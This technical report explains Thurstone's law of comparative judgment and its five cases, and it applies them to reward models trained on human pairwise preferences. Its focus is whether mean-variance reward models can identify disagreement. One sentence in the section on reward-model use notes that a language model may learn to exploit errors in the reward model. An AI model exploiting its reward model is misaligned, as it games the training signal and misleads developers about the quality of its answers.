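# Thurstonian scaling with unequal variances as a foundation for reward models

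## What is Thurstone's model, and what does a reward model share with it?

Thurstonian scaling is a method for measuring qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or the seriousness of an offence. People compare items in pairs and say which has more of the quality, and a statistical model turns their answers into positions on a scale. Louis L. Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published the central equation in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. Each item has a mean, which is its position on the scale, and a spread, which describes how much its perceived position varies from one judgment to the next.

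Developers of large language models now use a similar equation. They train a reward model, a neural network that scores responses, on people's choices between pairs of responses, and they usually assume that every response has the same spread. Since 2023, several research groups have dropped that assumption and built reward models that output a spread as well as a mean. They hope that a large spread will identify responses people disagree about. This depends on what the spread means and whether comparisons contain enough information to measure it.

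### The law of comparative judgment

Thurstone started from the fact that people's judgments are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two weights many times will sometimes call the first heavier and sometimes the second. He concluded that a person's reaction to an item fluctuates, and he named that reaction the "discriminal process". In *Psychophysical Analysis*, also from 1927, he wanted a term "as noncommittal as possible", since the nature of the process did not matter to him. A plainer name is latent value, the unobserved worth that an item has at one moment of judgment.

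Over many judgments, an item's latent values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Thurstone called σ the "discriminal dispersion", and σ² is the item variance. A handwriting sample that looks excellent one day and mediocre the next has a large σ. In *The Measurement of Value*, he later described the dispersion as the "subjective ambiguity or stability" of each item.

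For a single evaluator (the person who judges), Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing of items that makes the distributions normal, so he did not treat the normal shape as an assumption. The definition still has testable consequences, because the spacing that makes one item's distribution normal should also make its neighbours' distributions normal.

In a comparison, each of the two items draws a latent value and the evaluator prefers the item with the larger draw. The difference between the draws is itself normal. Its mean is μA − μB and its variance is σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB, where ρ is the correlation between the two draws in the same judgment. Item A wins whenever the difference is above zero, so:

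P(A beats B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Applying the inverse of Φ to an observed proportion gives a z-value, which equals the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation of the difference. Comparisons therefore give the gap only in units of that standard deviation.

An example of Thurstone's own, from *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, makes the point with three specimens. Each has a spread one and a half times that of the one before, so if A has a σ of 1, B has 1.5 and C has 2.25. B's mean lies 1 unit above A's, and C's mean lies 1.5 units above B's. With no correlation, the formula gives:

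- B against A: 1 / √(1 + 2.25) = 0.555, and Φ(0.555) = 0.71.
- C against B: 1.5 / √(2.25 + 5.06) = 0.555, and again Φ(0.555) = 0.71.

People prefer B to A exactly as often as they prefer C to B, although the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Anyone who assumed equal spreads would infer from these proportions that the three specimens are equally spaced.

Thurstone's law doesn't require the judgments to have a right answer. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone calls the proportions in the law "merely proportions of similar judgments". This is why he could move from weights and shades of grey to children's drawings and political opinions, and why the equation can also apply to a chatbot's responses.

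### The five cases

The full equation has too many unknowns. Each pair of items could have its own correlation, so every new observed proportion would add another unknown. Thurstone therefore listed five cases, most of which add an assumption to the one before.

| Case | Who judges | Correlation between draws | Spread of the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One evaluator, many times per pair | The same for all pairs | Free for each item |
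| II | Many evaluators, each once per pair | The same for all pairs | Free for each item |
| III | As in Case I or II | Zero | Free for each item |
| IV | As in Case I or II | Zero | Free, but not grossly different |
| V | As in Case I or II | Zero | Equal for all items |

For Case I, Thurstone compared the number of unknowns with the number of equations. Five items form ten pairs, which give ten observed proportions. Setting one item's mean to zero and its spread to one leaves nine unknowns, namely four means, four spreads and the shared correlation. He concluded that at least five items were needed, although having enough equations does not prove that the solution is unique.

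Case III assumes the correlation is zero, which Thurstone considered safe for complex items such as handwriting. This case matters most for the rest of the report because it keeps a separate variance for each item.

Case IV simplifies the arithmetic by assuming that the spreads are similar. √(σA² + σB²) is then close to 0.707 × (σA + σB), and using this approximation makes the equation linear and far easier to solve by hand. For spreads of 1 and 1.5, it gives 1.77, close to the exact value of 1.80. Thurstone expected this version to be the most useful in future work.

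Case V assumes that all the spreads are equal. The distance between two items is then 1.414 times their z-value, in units of the common σ. Thurstone thought this might be adequate for "rather coarse scaling", and noted that the educational psychologist Edward Thorndike had already relied on it for his handwriting scale without stating the theory. Thurstone warned against making the assumption "without experimental test".

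Later statisticians still settled on Case V. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) gives the basic Thurstone model as Φ(μA − μB), with no item-specific spread. One of its examples uses 303 students in Vienna who chose between universities for a semester abroad. London beat Paris by 186 votes to 91, and 26 students had no preference. Cattelan split the undecided votes evenly and estimated a worth of 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris. The model's probability for London is Φ(0.421) = 0.66, which matches the raw share of 199 in 303. The fit is good, but it cannot show whether students differed more about London than about Paris, because the model has no parameter for how much opinions of each university vary.

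### One equation, two kinds of variance

Cases I and II have the same equation, but σ means something different in each. Suppose A is chosen over B in 60 of 100 judgments. In Case I, one person made all 100 judgments, so the variance describes that person's inconsistency. In Case II, 100 people made one judgment each, and each might give the same answer if asked again, so the variance may describe stable differences of taste. Distinguishing inconsistency from differences of taste requires repeated judgments by the same people.

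Thurstone treated the normal distribution as a matter of definition for one evaluator, but as an assumption for a group. He thought the assumption was safe as long as prejudices about certain features of an item did not divide the group. People who compare chatbot responses can easily break that condition by splitting into two firm camps, for instance over whether the chatbot should have refused a request.

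Current practice often merges the two meanings of the variance. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where readers prefer the labels for points on a map, uses Case V and attributes the variance both to differences between participants and to changes in one participant's preferences on repetition, with a single normal distribution covering both. This is harmless if only the means are of interest, but it is a serious gap for anyone who wants to interpret the variance as disagreement.

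### What a reward model is

A language model that has only learned to predict text may give unhelpful or unsafe answers. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) divide the method into three stages. Developers first fine-tune the language model on good example responses. They then collect comparisons between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. Developers use comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

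An example of the training data comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback that the survey uses as its running example. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised the user to check recent sources. The evaluator preferred the second answer. The record contains the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but no score for either response.

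To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and remove its final layer, which predicts the next word. The remaining layers turn a prompt and response into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Meta's LLaMA 7B. A new layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers to give a single score, the reward r. In Thurstone's terms, the item is a response to a given prompt and r is its mean.

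Training then needs a rule that connects scores to choices. As *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes, this is typically the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the evaluator's choice. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss over the dataset. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

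*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) describes the two main ways developers use a finished reward model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. For example, in an experiment in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), reward models chose among eight responses written by the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 1,000 prompts. In policy optimisation, the third stage of the survey's pipeline, an algorithm changes the language model to raise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the language model may learn to exploit errors in the reward model instead of giving better answers.

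In standard practice, both uses take one number per response, so disagreement among evaluators about a response can affect the outcome only by changing that response's score.

### Why Bradley-Terry is Case V with different noise

The Bradley-Terry formula contains no latent draws, but it can be derived from Thurstone's Case V by changing the noise distribution. In Case V, each response's latent value is its reward r plus normal noise that is independent across responses and has the same distribution for all of them. If the noise instead follows a Gumbel distribution (also called the double exponential), the difference between two draws follows a logistic distribution, and the chance that A's draw is larger is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula.

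Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment...*, credits Holman and Marley with proving that Case V with double exponential (Gumbel) noise is equivalent to Luce's Choice Axiom, a general rule of choice that reduces to Bradley-Terry for pairs. The paper adds that, for paired comparisons, other noise distributions also produce Bradley-Terry. A good Bradley-Terry fit is therefore no evidence that latent values follow a Gumbel distribution.

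The change of curve matters less than the equal-variance assumption, which stays the same. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model by assuming that the difference between the two scores is logistic, that its mean is rA − rB, and that its scale parameter is 1. The last of these is the equal-variance assumption, which gives every comparison the same amount of noise, whether the prompt asks for a capital city or a love poem.

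### Adding a second output

A mean-variance reward model relaxes that assumption for each response separately. An early version comes from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their concern was "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a judgment but that the reward model never receives as input, such as who the evaluator is. Their network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every response. When an evaluator prefers A to B, the loss is:

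−log Φ( (μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²) )

This is Thurstone's Case III, with a neural network in place of a table of items. Unlike the table, the network can give a mean and a variance to a response it has never seen. Even with unlimited comparisons, σ would stay above zero wherever hidden context affects the judgments. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that σ is not meant to capture the network's uncertainty from limited data.

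*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) leaves the body of the network unchanged and replaces its single final layer with two. The first outputs the mean. The second outputs a number that the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), converts into a positive variance.

Other designs change the denominator. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps Thurstone's correlation term during training and estimates ρ from the share of evaluators who called the pair a tie. It also uses the strength of each preference. A difference of less than 0.5 between the latent values counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the amount of noise depends on the prompt and is the same for both responses. For a given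 reward gap, a noisier prompt moves the preference probability closer to one half. The model can therefore represent a contentious question, but not a pair in which only one answer is contentious.

### A 60:40 split

Split votes are common in the data used to train reward models. In MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 response pairs with four evaluators each, Zhang and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs, even after setting aside cases with only ties and slight preferences. In HelpSteer2, a similar dataset, the figure was 24%. Length was a frequent cause of disagreement. For example, two responses to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long.

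Imagine that a hundred evaluators compare those two answers and sixty prefer the long one. The z-value for 60% is 0.25. Suppose also that the other responses on the scale have a standard deviation of 1, which fixes the unit, and that latent values are independent. At least two accounts fit the vote:

- **A small difference in means.** Both answers have a standard deviation of 1, and the long one is better by 0.36. Then 0.36 / √(1 + 1) = 0.25.
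- **A large variance.** The long answer is better by a full unit, but both answers have a standard deviation of 2.8. Then 1 / √(2.8² + 2.8²) = 0.25.

A developer would want to know which account is true. Under the first, the long answer's latent value falls two or more units below its mean in about one judgment in forty. Under the second, that happens in almost one judgment in four, so a sizeable minority of judgments are very unfavorable to an answer that looks clearly better on average.

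A Bradley-Terry model gives the same result in both situations. If developers train it on the soft label, the 60% share, the best-fitting reward gap is log(60/40) = 0.41. Fang and colleagues describe the model as absorbing disagreement by shrinking the margin between the two rewards. If developers train on the majority vote instead, they record the pair as a win for the long answer, just as they would after a unanimous vote. Either way, the model can represent only a difference in means. A mean-variance reward model can represent both situations, but this vote fits them equally well, so choosing between them requires other data or assumptions built into the model.

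## When is the equal-variance assumption wrong, and what does the error cost?

A single vote of 60 to 40 is always consistent with Case V, because some gap between the two means reproduces it. For the same reason, researchers cannot test the assumption with preference data that has only one pair of responses per prompt. Once people compare every pair among three or more items, Case V makes predictions that can turn out to be wrong.

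### What Case V predicts

Under Case V, the difference between two latent values has the same standard deviation for every pair. Taking that standard deviation as the unit, a pair's z-value is simply the gap between the two means, and gaps add up along a chain:

zAC = zAB + zBC

Suppose 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. Each z-value is 0.674 and their sum is 1.349, so Case V predicts that 91% will prefer A to C.

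A cruder check uses only the order of the proportions. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, an economics paper on inconsistent choice, set out three versions of transitivity:

- **Weak:** A beats C at least half the time.
- **Moderate:** A beats C more often than the smaller of the two proportions, unless all three proportions are equal.
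- **Strong:** A beats C at least as often as the larger of the two proportions, and more often if both are above one half.

If the first two proportions are 60% and 80%, weak transitivity requires at least 50% in the third comparison, moderate transitivity requires more than 60%, and strong transitivity requires more than 80%.

Case V implies the strong version because zAC is the sum of zAB and zBC, so when both are positive it is larger than either. Case III guarantees only the moderate version. Let dAB be √(σA² + σB²), the standard deviation of the difference between A and B. The gaps between means still add up, so dAC × zAC = dAB × zAB + dBC × zBC. The right-hand side is at least (dAB + dBC) times the smaller z-value. These standard deviations satisfy the triangle inequality, so dAB + dBC is greater than dAC. Therefore zAC is above the smaller z-value, unless all three are zero, but it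 can be below the larger one.

He and Natenzon show that moderate transitivity also holds when the latent values are correlated, provided they are jointly normal. Without normality, it can fail: three dice can be numbered so that the first usually beats the second, the second usually beats the third, and the third usually beats the first. Morrison (1963), in *Testable Conditions for Triads of Paired Comparison Choices*, examined 42 models that relax Case V and found that transitivity could fail in most of them.

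### Three items, one of them erratic

Let A have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. B has a mean of 1 and C a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. A might be an answer that delights some people and irritates others, while B is reliably good and C reliably mediocre. Case III gives:

- A against B: 0.2 / √(4 + 0.25) = 0.097, so A wins 54% of the time.
- A against C: 1.2 / √(4 + 0.25) = 0.582, so A wins 72% of the time.
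- B against C: 1 / √(0.25 + 0.25) = 1.414, so B wins 92% of the time.

The z-values are not additive. Adding those for A over B and B over C gives 0.097 + 1.414 = 1.511, which would mean that A beats C 93% of the time instead of 72%. Strong transitivity fails because 72% is below the larger of the two win rates, 92%, but moderate transitivity holds because 72% is above the smaller, 54%.

An analyst who assumes equal variances will still get a scale from these numbers. The usual method is to average each item's z-values against all the items, counting zero for the item against itself. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, a series of three short papers, proved that this gives the least-squares solution, the one whose gaps come closest to the observed z-values. Here it gives:

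- A: (0 + 0.097 + 0.582) / 3 = 0.226
- B: (−0.097 + 0 + 1.414) / 3 = 0.439
- C: (−0.582 − 1.414 + 0) / 3 = −0.665

The fitted scale ranks B above A and implies that A beats B only 42% of the time, although A has the higher mean and wins most of their direct comparisons. B ranks higher because it almost always beats C. Under Case V, only a large distance can produce such a near-certain win, but this one comes mostly from the small spreads of B and C.

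The Bradley-Terry model makes the same mistake. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, it ranks items by their total share of wins, and B's total (0.46 + 0.92 = 1.38) exceeds A's (0.54 + 0.72 = 1.26). B does win more often against this field, but the scale is supposed to measure means, and A has the higher mean.

Mosteller showed in the second paper that when some items have an aberrant standard deviation, the Case V solution still spaces all the other items properly. If we stretch the fitted scale in the example to put C back at 0 and B at 1, A is at 0.81 instead of 1.2. A large spread shrinks all of an item's z-values, so the item is placed too close to the centre of the others. It therefore scores too low if it is better than the others and too high if it is worse.

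### Testing the fit

Mosteller's third paper supplies a significance test. The analyst fits Case V, converts the fitted positions back into proportions and compares them with the observed ones. Raw proportions are awkward to compare because their sampling error depends on their size, so Mosteller first turned each proportion p into an angle, arcsin √p. In degrees, the angle has a sampling variance of about 821/n for n judgments per pair, whatever the value of p. The statistic is:

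χ² = n × Σ (fitted angle − observed angle)² / 821

With k items, the χ² test has (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, which is one for three items and none for two. In the A, B, C example, the fitted angles are off by 7.1, 6.4 and 5.2 degrees, so χ² is 0.144 × n, where n is the number of judgments per pair. A hundred judgments per pair would give 14.4, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. If the observed proportions equal the true ones, 27 judgments per pair are just enough to reach the threshold.

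Milder differences in spread are much harder to detect. For Thurstone's three specimens, with spreads of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, the comparison of C with A has a z-value of 2.5 / √(1 + 5.06) = 1.015, which corresponds to a win rate of 84.5%. Case V predicts 86.6% from the two 71% wins. By Mosteller's formula, a discrepancy this small would take about 2,500 judgments per pair to reach the threshold, yet Case V would still wrongly space the specimens equally.

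Mosteller acknowledged that the test is weak at detecting violations of Case V. In his example of three closely spaced items with 48 judgments per pair, one proportion would have to differ from its Case V value by 0.125 to raise the chance of rejection from 5% to 16%, and by about 0.25 to raise it to 50%.

He also described how well the test detects different violations. It is very poor at detecting non-normal latent values, though he considered this unimportant. It is sensitive to items that differ on more than one quality. Unequal spreads, he wrote, sometimes produce a high χ² and sometimes don't. If only one item's spread differs from the others, the test is likely to miss it when that item's mean is near the centre.

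The three-item example doesn't support that last point. The z-values fall short of adding up by 0.93, and this amount depends on the gap between B and C and on the spreads, but not on A's mean. Moving A to 0.5, halfway between B and C, leaves the shortfall unchanged but reduces the damage, because Case V then puts A in the right place. The test becomes insensitive to A's spread when the other items are close together. If B and C had the same mean, the z-values would add up exactly, however large A's spread was.

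Some popular measures of fit are worse than no test. Revelle's *thurstone*, the manual page for a scaling function in R, describes an index based on squared residuals divided by the squared original values. In the page's example, 100 random rankings of five items produce a fit that is "practically perfect, even though the data are meaningless". Random rankings produce proportions near one half, and a Case V scale easily reproduces these by placing all the items close together.

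Five items can be ranked in 120 ways and seven in 5,040, so most possible rankings never occur in a sample of ordinary size, and standard tests of fit become unreliable. Tsai and Yao (2000), in *Testing Thurstonian Case V ranking models using posterior predictive checks*, studied posterior predictive checks as an alternative. In such a check, the analyst estimates the range of parameter values that are plausible given the data, simulates many datasets from those values, and computes a summary of each, such as the share of people who rank one item above another. If the real data's summary lies far outside the simulated range, the model does not fit the data in that respect.

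Tsai and Yao generated artificial rankings that violated Case V, either because the items had unequal variances or because the rankers came from different populations. They varied the sample size and tried several summaries, and concluded that the checks detect both local and global misfit even when the data are sparse. The second violation is as important as the first for anyone interested in disagreement, because a mixture of two groups with different tastes can make Case V fail even if the variances within each group are equal.

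### What real data show

Tests have often failed to reject Case V. Mosteller illustrated his test with the 1948 American League baseball season, in which each pair of the eight teams played about 22 games. A team's latent value is its performance on the day. The test gave χ² = 14.78 on 21 degrees of freedom, with a p-value between 0.80 and 0.90, so there was no sign that some teams were more erratic than others. Other baseball seasons tended to fit better than expected by chance. One explanation suggested to Mosteller was that each pair's record mixes home and away games. If a team has a 25% chance of winning each home game against a rival and a 75% chance of winning each away game, its total wins vary less than if it had a 50% chance in every game.

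Case V also fits the survey of 303 Vienna students well. If undecided votes are again split evenly, the estimates Cattelan reports for the six universities reproduce all fifteen observed shares to within 3.4 percentage points. The largest error is for St. Gallen against Stockholm, where the observed share is 59.4% and the model gives 62.7%.

Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt (2005), in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*, analyzed one dataset where the equal-variance assumption succeeded and one where it failed. They used each person's whole pattern of answers, which contains more information than the separate proportions. In the first dataset, 57 Spanish psychology students ranked four career areas. Case V fitted acceptably (χ² = 16.91 on 14 degrees of freedom, p = 0.26), and Case III, which allows a separate variance for each area, brought no significant improvement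 (p = 0.85). With only 57 students, this is weak evidence that the variances are equal. The fit test also gave an odd result in this small sample, a p-value of 0.02 for Case III, although a model with more freedom cannot fit the data less closely.

In the second dataset, 294 students compared seven compact cars in all 21 pairs. Case III, which gives each car its own variance, clearly failed to fit (χ² = 431.30 on 218 degrees of freedom). Case V is a special case of Case III, so it failed too. The model fitted only when the cars' latent values could also be correlated (χ² = 182.30 on 204 degrees of freedom, p = 0.86).

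Violations of strong transitivity are common too. He and Natenzon cite a 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues which found that choices often satisfy the weak and moderate versions and frequently violate the strong one. They describe three examples:

| Who chose | First two results | Case V prediction for the third | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison inmates judging which rectangle was larger | 85% and 50% | 85% | 67% |
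| Students choosing between lotteries | 95% and 50% | 95% | 78% |
| Female túngara frogs choosing between mating calls | 63% and 84% | 91% | 69% |

All three sets of results satisfy moderate transitivity, so Case III could accommodate them, but unequal variances are not the only explanation. The two rectangles in the 85% comparison had similar shapes, which made a small difference in area easier to see than the same difference between rectangles of different shapes. Thurstone's full equation would represent this as a correlation between similar items.

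Morrison cautions that a researcher who searches a large dataset will always find some intransitive triads, and that an excess of them refutes none of the transitivity conditions unless the researcher can predict which items will produce them. The lottery experiment nearly meets this standard. The experimenters adjusted two lotteries until each student was roughly indifferent between them, then added a third that was plainly better than one of the two but hard to compare with the other.

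### Wrong variances or the wrong curve?

Case V also assumes normal noise, so a failure of additivity could in principle come from its shape. Thurstone regarded the normal curve as provisional. In a passage that Yellott quotes, he suggested trying "triangular and other forms of distribution" to see whether they gave smaller errors.

In practice the choice of curve rarely matters. *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) places the two standard models in a single family. Each item's score is a gamma random variable, which can represent the waiting time until a competitor has scored r points. The model is Bradley-Terry when r is 1 and approaches Thurstone's Case V as r grows. According to a review, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992) found that the models are often very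 similar empirically. Yellott notes that the psychologist Duncan Luce had already published a table of nearly identical predictions in 1959.

The normal and logistic curves give similar predictions except in the tails. If A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time each, the normal curve predicts that A beats C 91.1% of the time, and the logistic curve predicts 90.0%. Even with 1,000 judgments, the standard error of a 90% share is 0.9 points, nearly as large as that difference. If the two win rates are 95% instead, the logistic model gives C one chance in 360 of beating A, and the normal model gives it one in 2,000.

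In the A, B, C example, the chain through B predicts 93.5% under the normal curve and 93.2% under the logistic, but the true figure is 72%. Changing the curve does not fix the error because any model that turns the difference between two means into a probability through one fixed increasing curve implies strong transitivity, whatever the curve's shape. The shape of the noise therefore cannot explain a true failure of strong transitivity.

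When strong transitivity holds and only additivity fails, it is much harder to tell unequal variances from a wrong choice of curve. For Thurstone's specimens, the true share was 84.5%, but Case V predicts 86.6%. The logistic curve predicts 85.8%, which removes about two-fifths of the discrepancy without any change to the variances. An analyst could attribute the remaining 1.3 points to sampling error and miss that one specimen's spread was more than twice another's.

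### The case for keeping Case V

Mosteller called equal standard deviations "a reasonable first approximation", and they are a good statistical starting point because they leave fewer parameters to estimate. With seven items, Case V estimates six means relative to the seventh from 21 pairwise proportions. Case III also estimates six relative standard deviations from the same proportions.

The additional variance parameters are also the hardest to estimate. Every proportion gives direct information about the means, but the variances must be inferred from the small amounts by which z-values fail to add up. If it takes thousands of judgments to establish that Thurstone's specimens depart from Case V, a Case III fit to a hundred judgments per pair will produce standard deviations that mostly reflect sampling error. That error also affects the estimated means, since each z-value is the difference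 between two means divided by a combination of those standard deviations. For the career rankings, three extra variance parameters reduced the raw measure of misfit only from 15.42 to 13.76.

The problem is worse when votes are nearly unanimous, because a few votes either way can then change the z-value a great deal. If everyone prefers the same item, the z-value is infinite. Mosteller says the usual remedy is to discard z-values beyond about 2. This protects the means, but it also removes comparisons between distant items, where unequal variances affect the z-values most.

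Reward-model datasets have few judgments per pair by these standards. With MultiPref's four evaluators per pair, even the extreme A, B, C example would contribute only about 0.6 to Mosteller's statistic, well below the threshold of 3.84. Pooling results across many prompts could make up for the small number of evaluators, but only if people had compared at least three responses to each prompt.

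## Can comparisons alone reveal how much each item varies?

More judgments reduce sampling error, but they can't distinguish two sets of variances that predict exactly the same choices. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the distribution of the observable data determines it uniquely. Whether comparisons identify the item variances depends on how many items people compare, which pairs they see and where the means lie.

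That is true even if latent values are independent, as Case III assumes. Without independence, many more models fit the same choices, as Tsai discusses in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models* (2000). *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that recovering such models requires choices of the best of three items.

### Zero and unit

Two changes to a Case III model never affect its predictions. Adding the same constant to every mean leaves the gaps between means unchanged. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number c multiplies both μA − μB and √(σA² + σB²) by c, so their ratio stays the same. Fang and colleagues state both facts for reward models as their Proposition 1.

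In the earlier example, items A, B and C had means of 1.2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. If we multiply everything by 10 and then add 100 to the means, the means become 112, 110 and 100, and the standard deviations become 20, 5 and 5. A still beats B 54% of the time and C 72% of the time.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Thurstone used one item's mean as the zero and its standard deviation as the unit. A Bradley-Terry model needs only a choice of zero, because its noise is fixed in advance and sets the unit. In a mean-variance model, a standard deviation of 20 is neither large nor small by itself. Comparisons can at best establish ratios, such as A's standard deviation being four times B's.

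### Counting unknowns

With n items there are n means and n standard deviations. Fixing the zero and the unit of the scale leaves 2n − 2 unknowns. Comparing every pair gives n(n − 1)/2 proportions.

| Items | Unknowns | Proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |
| 7 | 12 | 21 |

Thurstone made this count and concluded that four items were the minimum. (His minimum of five for Case I allowed for an unknown correlation.) A proper test of Case III needs at least five items, because only then are there more proportions than unknowns. With three or four, the data can still contradict the model by violating an inequality such as moderate transitivity, but otherwise the model can fit almost any proportions.

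Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, give an example with three items, here called P, Q and R. The first two rows below are theirs, and the third is another solution of the same equations.

| Means of P, Q, R | Variances of P, Q, R |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 0.18, 2.82, 6.07 |
| 1, 2, 3.6 | 1.63, 1.37, 0.06 |

In every row, Q beats P 72% of the time, R beats Q 91% of the time and R beats P 98% of the time. R has the largest variance in the first two rows and the smallest in the third. No change of zero or unit turns one row into another, so the rows are different descriptions of the items, and even unlimited comparisons could not show which one is correct.

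Comparisons among three items sometimes reveal more than this. For A, B and C, measured in units of the gap between B and C, A's standard deviation is between 1.91 and 2.08 in every solution, while those of B and C could each be anywhere from 0 to 0.71. An analyst couldn't recover all three variances but could safely conclude that A varies far more than the other two.

### How a variance affects comparisons

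A formula from Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, explains why A's variance is so visible. Suppose two reference items, B and C, have equal standard deviations, and use that standard deviation as the unit. The variance of any other item A is then:

σA² = 2 × zBC² / (zAC − zAB)² − 1

Direct comparisons put B and C 1.414 z-units apart, but comparing each of them with A gives z-values of 0.582 and 0.097, which differ by only 0.485. The gap is smaller because A varies more than B or C, and the size of the reduction measures A's variance relative to theirs. The formula gives a variance ratio of 2 × 1.414² / 0.485² − 1 = 16, so A's standard deviation is four times that of B or C, as it should be.

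The formula needs two items known to have equal standard deviations. Adams and Messick show that four suitable items can identify such a pair from the data. Two of the four must tie with each other but have different win rates against a third, so they have equal means and unequal standard deviations. If the fourth item's z-values against the tied pair are in the same ratio as the third's, then the third and fourth have equal standard deviations. Every other mean and variance then follows, up to the choice of zero and unit.

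Few sets of items will meet these conditions. For the general case, Adams and Messick proved only that no changes besides shifting and rescaling work for every dataset. A particular dataset may allow other changes, as P, Q and R do. Adams and Messick described finding all the solutions as an unsolved problem, and Suppes and Zinnes knew of no answer to it six years later.

### Enough equations, but no unique answer

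If all the means are equal, every proportion is one half whatever the variances, because variances affect choices only by blurring differences between means. A hundred such items would give 4,950 proportions for 198 unknowns, but no information about which items vary most. In the formula, both zBC and zAC − zAB become zero, so the ratio is undefined.

The choice of pairs can be just as damaging. Suppose a developer always compares a response from a new language model with one from an old model. Each comparison depends on the sum of the two responses' variances. Adding an amount to every new-model variance and subtracting the same amount from every old-model variance leaves all the sums unchanged. If all the variances were 1, for example, the data would fit equally well with 1.9 for the new model and 0.1 for the old. Even with ten responses from each model, which would provide 100 proportions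 for 38 unknowns, evaluators' choices could not show which model's responses they disagreed about. The developer would also need to compare some pairs of responses from the same model, and the two responses in each of those pairs would need different means.

Even when people compare every pair and the means are well spread out, a balanced count does not guarantee a unique solution. These two sets of four items predict the same six proportions:

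| Means | Variances |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.27, 1.09, 1.00, 1.00 |
| 0, 1, 2.2, 3.6 | 1.05, 1.31, 1.70, 2.22 |

In the first set the variances are nearly equal and fall slightly from the worst item to the best. In the second they more than double.

A fifth item adds four proportions and only two unknowns, which in principle separates the two accounts. Suppose the first row is true and the new item has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1. The second account fits best when it gives that item a mean of about 5.17 and a variance of about 2.71. Those values reproduce two of the new proportions exactly and miss the other two by less than 0.02 percentage points. People would have to judge the pair with the larger miss about 600,000 times for that miss to equal one standard error. The second account resembles Thurstone's three specimens, whose gaps and spreads grew together. Stretching one end of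 the scale changes gaps and spreads in proportion, so comparisons between neighbours barely change.

*Thurstonian psychophysics* (Iverson, 1987) offers a more positive result. It derives the normality of latent values from a broader theory of "random comparisons". According to its published summary, it reaches "satisfactory conclusions" about the uniqueness of the Case III scale under reasonable assumptions. Those assumptions must exclude the counterexamples above, and a proof of uniqueness does not show how many judgments an analyst would need.

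### Each prompt has its own scale

Reward-model data have a further gap. Evaluators compare responses to the same prompt, so nobody judges a love poem against the name of a capital city. Let r(x, y) be the mean and s(x, y) the standard deviation of response y to prompt x. For each prompt, choose any number b(x) and any positive number c(x), and make these replacements:

- r(x, y) becomes c(x) × r(x, y) + b(x).
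- s(x, y) becomes c(x) × s(x, y).

Both responses in a comparison share the same x, so the b(x) terms cancel in the difference between the means, and c(x) cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The probability of every comparison, and therefore the likelihood of the dataset, stays the same. Fang and colleagues state their proposition with one b and one c for all prompts, but the same algebra allows a different pair for each prompt.

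Suppose a model assigns standard deviations of 3 and 1 to two answers about necklaces, and 0.3 and 0.1 to two answers about a capital city. The necklace answers appear to vary ten times as much. But setting c(x) to 10 for the capital-city prompt, which multiplies its means and standard deviations by 10, removes the difference without changing any prediction, so comparisons within each prompt cannot show that responses to one prompt vary more than responses to another.

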